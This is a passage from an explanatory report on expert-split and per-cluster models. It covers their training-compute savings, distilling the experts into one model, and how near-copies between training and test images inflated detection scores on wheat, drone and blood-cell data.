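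Sixteen experts, with four active at a time, matched the perplexity of an ordinary model with 6.7 billion parameters after 29% as much training computation. The 16 experts had 20.8 billion parameters in total, of which 5.2 billion were active at a time.

A single model may be able to learn what the separate experts learned. McAllister and colleagues trained one image generator to imitate the experts and report that it preserved the experts' image quality. If so, separate experts may be more useful for making training easier than for running the finished system.

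### Near-copies in the test data

Test scores can also be too high when the test data contains near-copies of the training data. Patil and colleagues measured this effect on object detectors. They first divided the images at random into training and validation data, then grouped similar images into clusters and kept each cluster on one side of the split. On the drone images, this removed 98.5% of the near-copies. The table shows detection scores, from 0 to 100, on the validation data and on a separate test set.

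| Images | Random split: validation | Random split: test | Clusters kept together: validation | Clusters kept together: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat fields | 80.0 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Drone video | 38.0 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Blood cells | 92.4 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.5 |

The random split overstated performance by 7 to 19 points. Keeping clusters together removed most of this gap, while the test scores barely changed on the first two collections. Some of the gap remained for wheat because the test images came from different regions.

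This inflation is much larger than most of the gains from separate models. Those gains could still be real, because near-copies in the test data help a universal model too. But a system with many more parameters may memorise more of them, which would exaggerate its advantage. McGiff and colleagues split their instructions at random, and web pages often repeat each other's text, so both kinds of language test could be affected. The tests by Qu and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem because their test domains were absent from training.

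To test per-cluster models, developers can hold out whole websites or video sequences within each cluster and remove any remaining near-copies. Holding out whole clusters would make a proper test impossible, because those clusters would have no models of their own.
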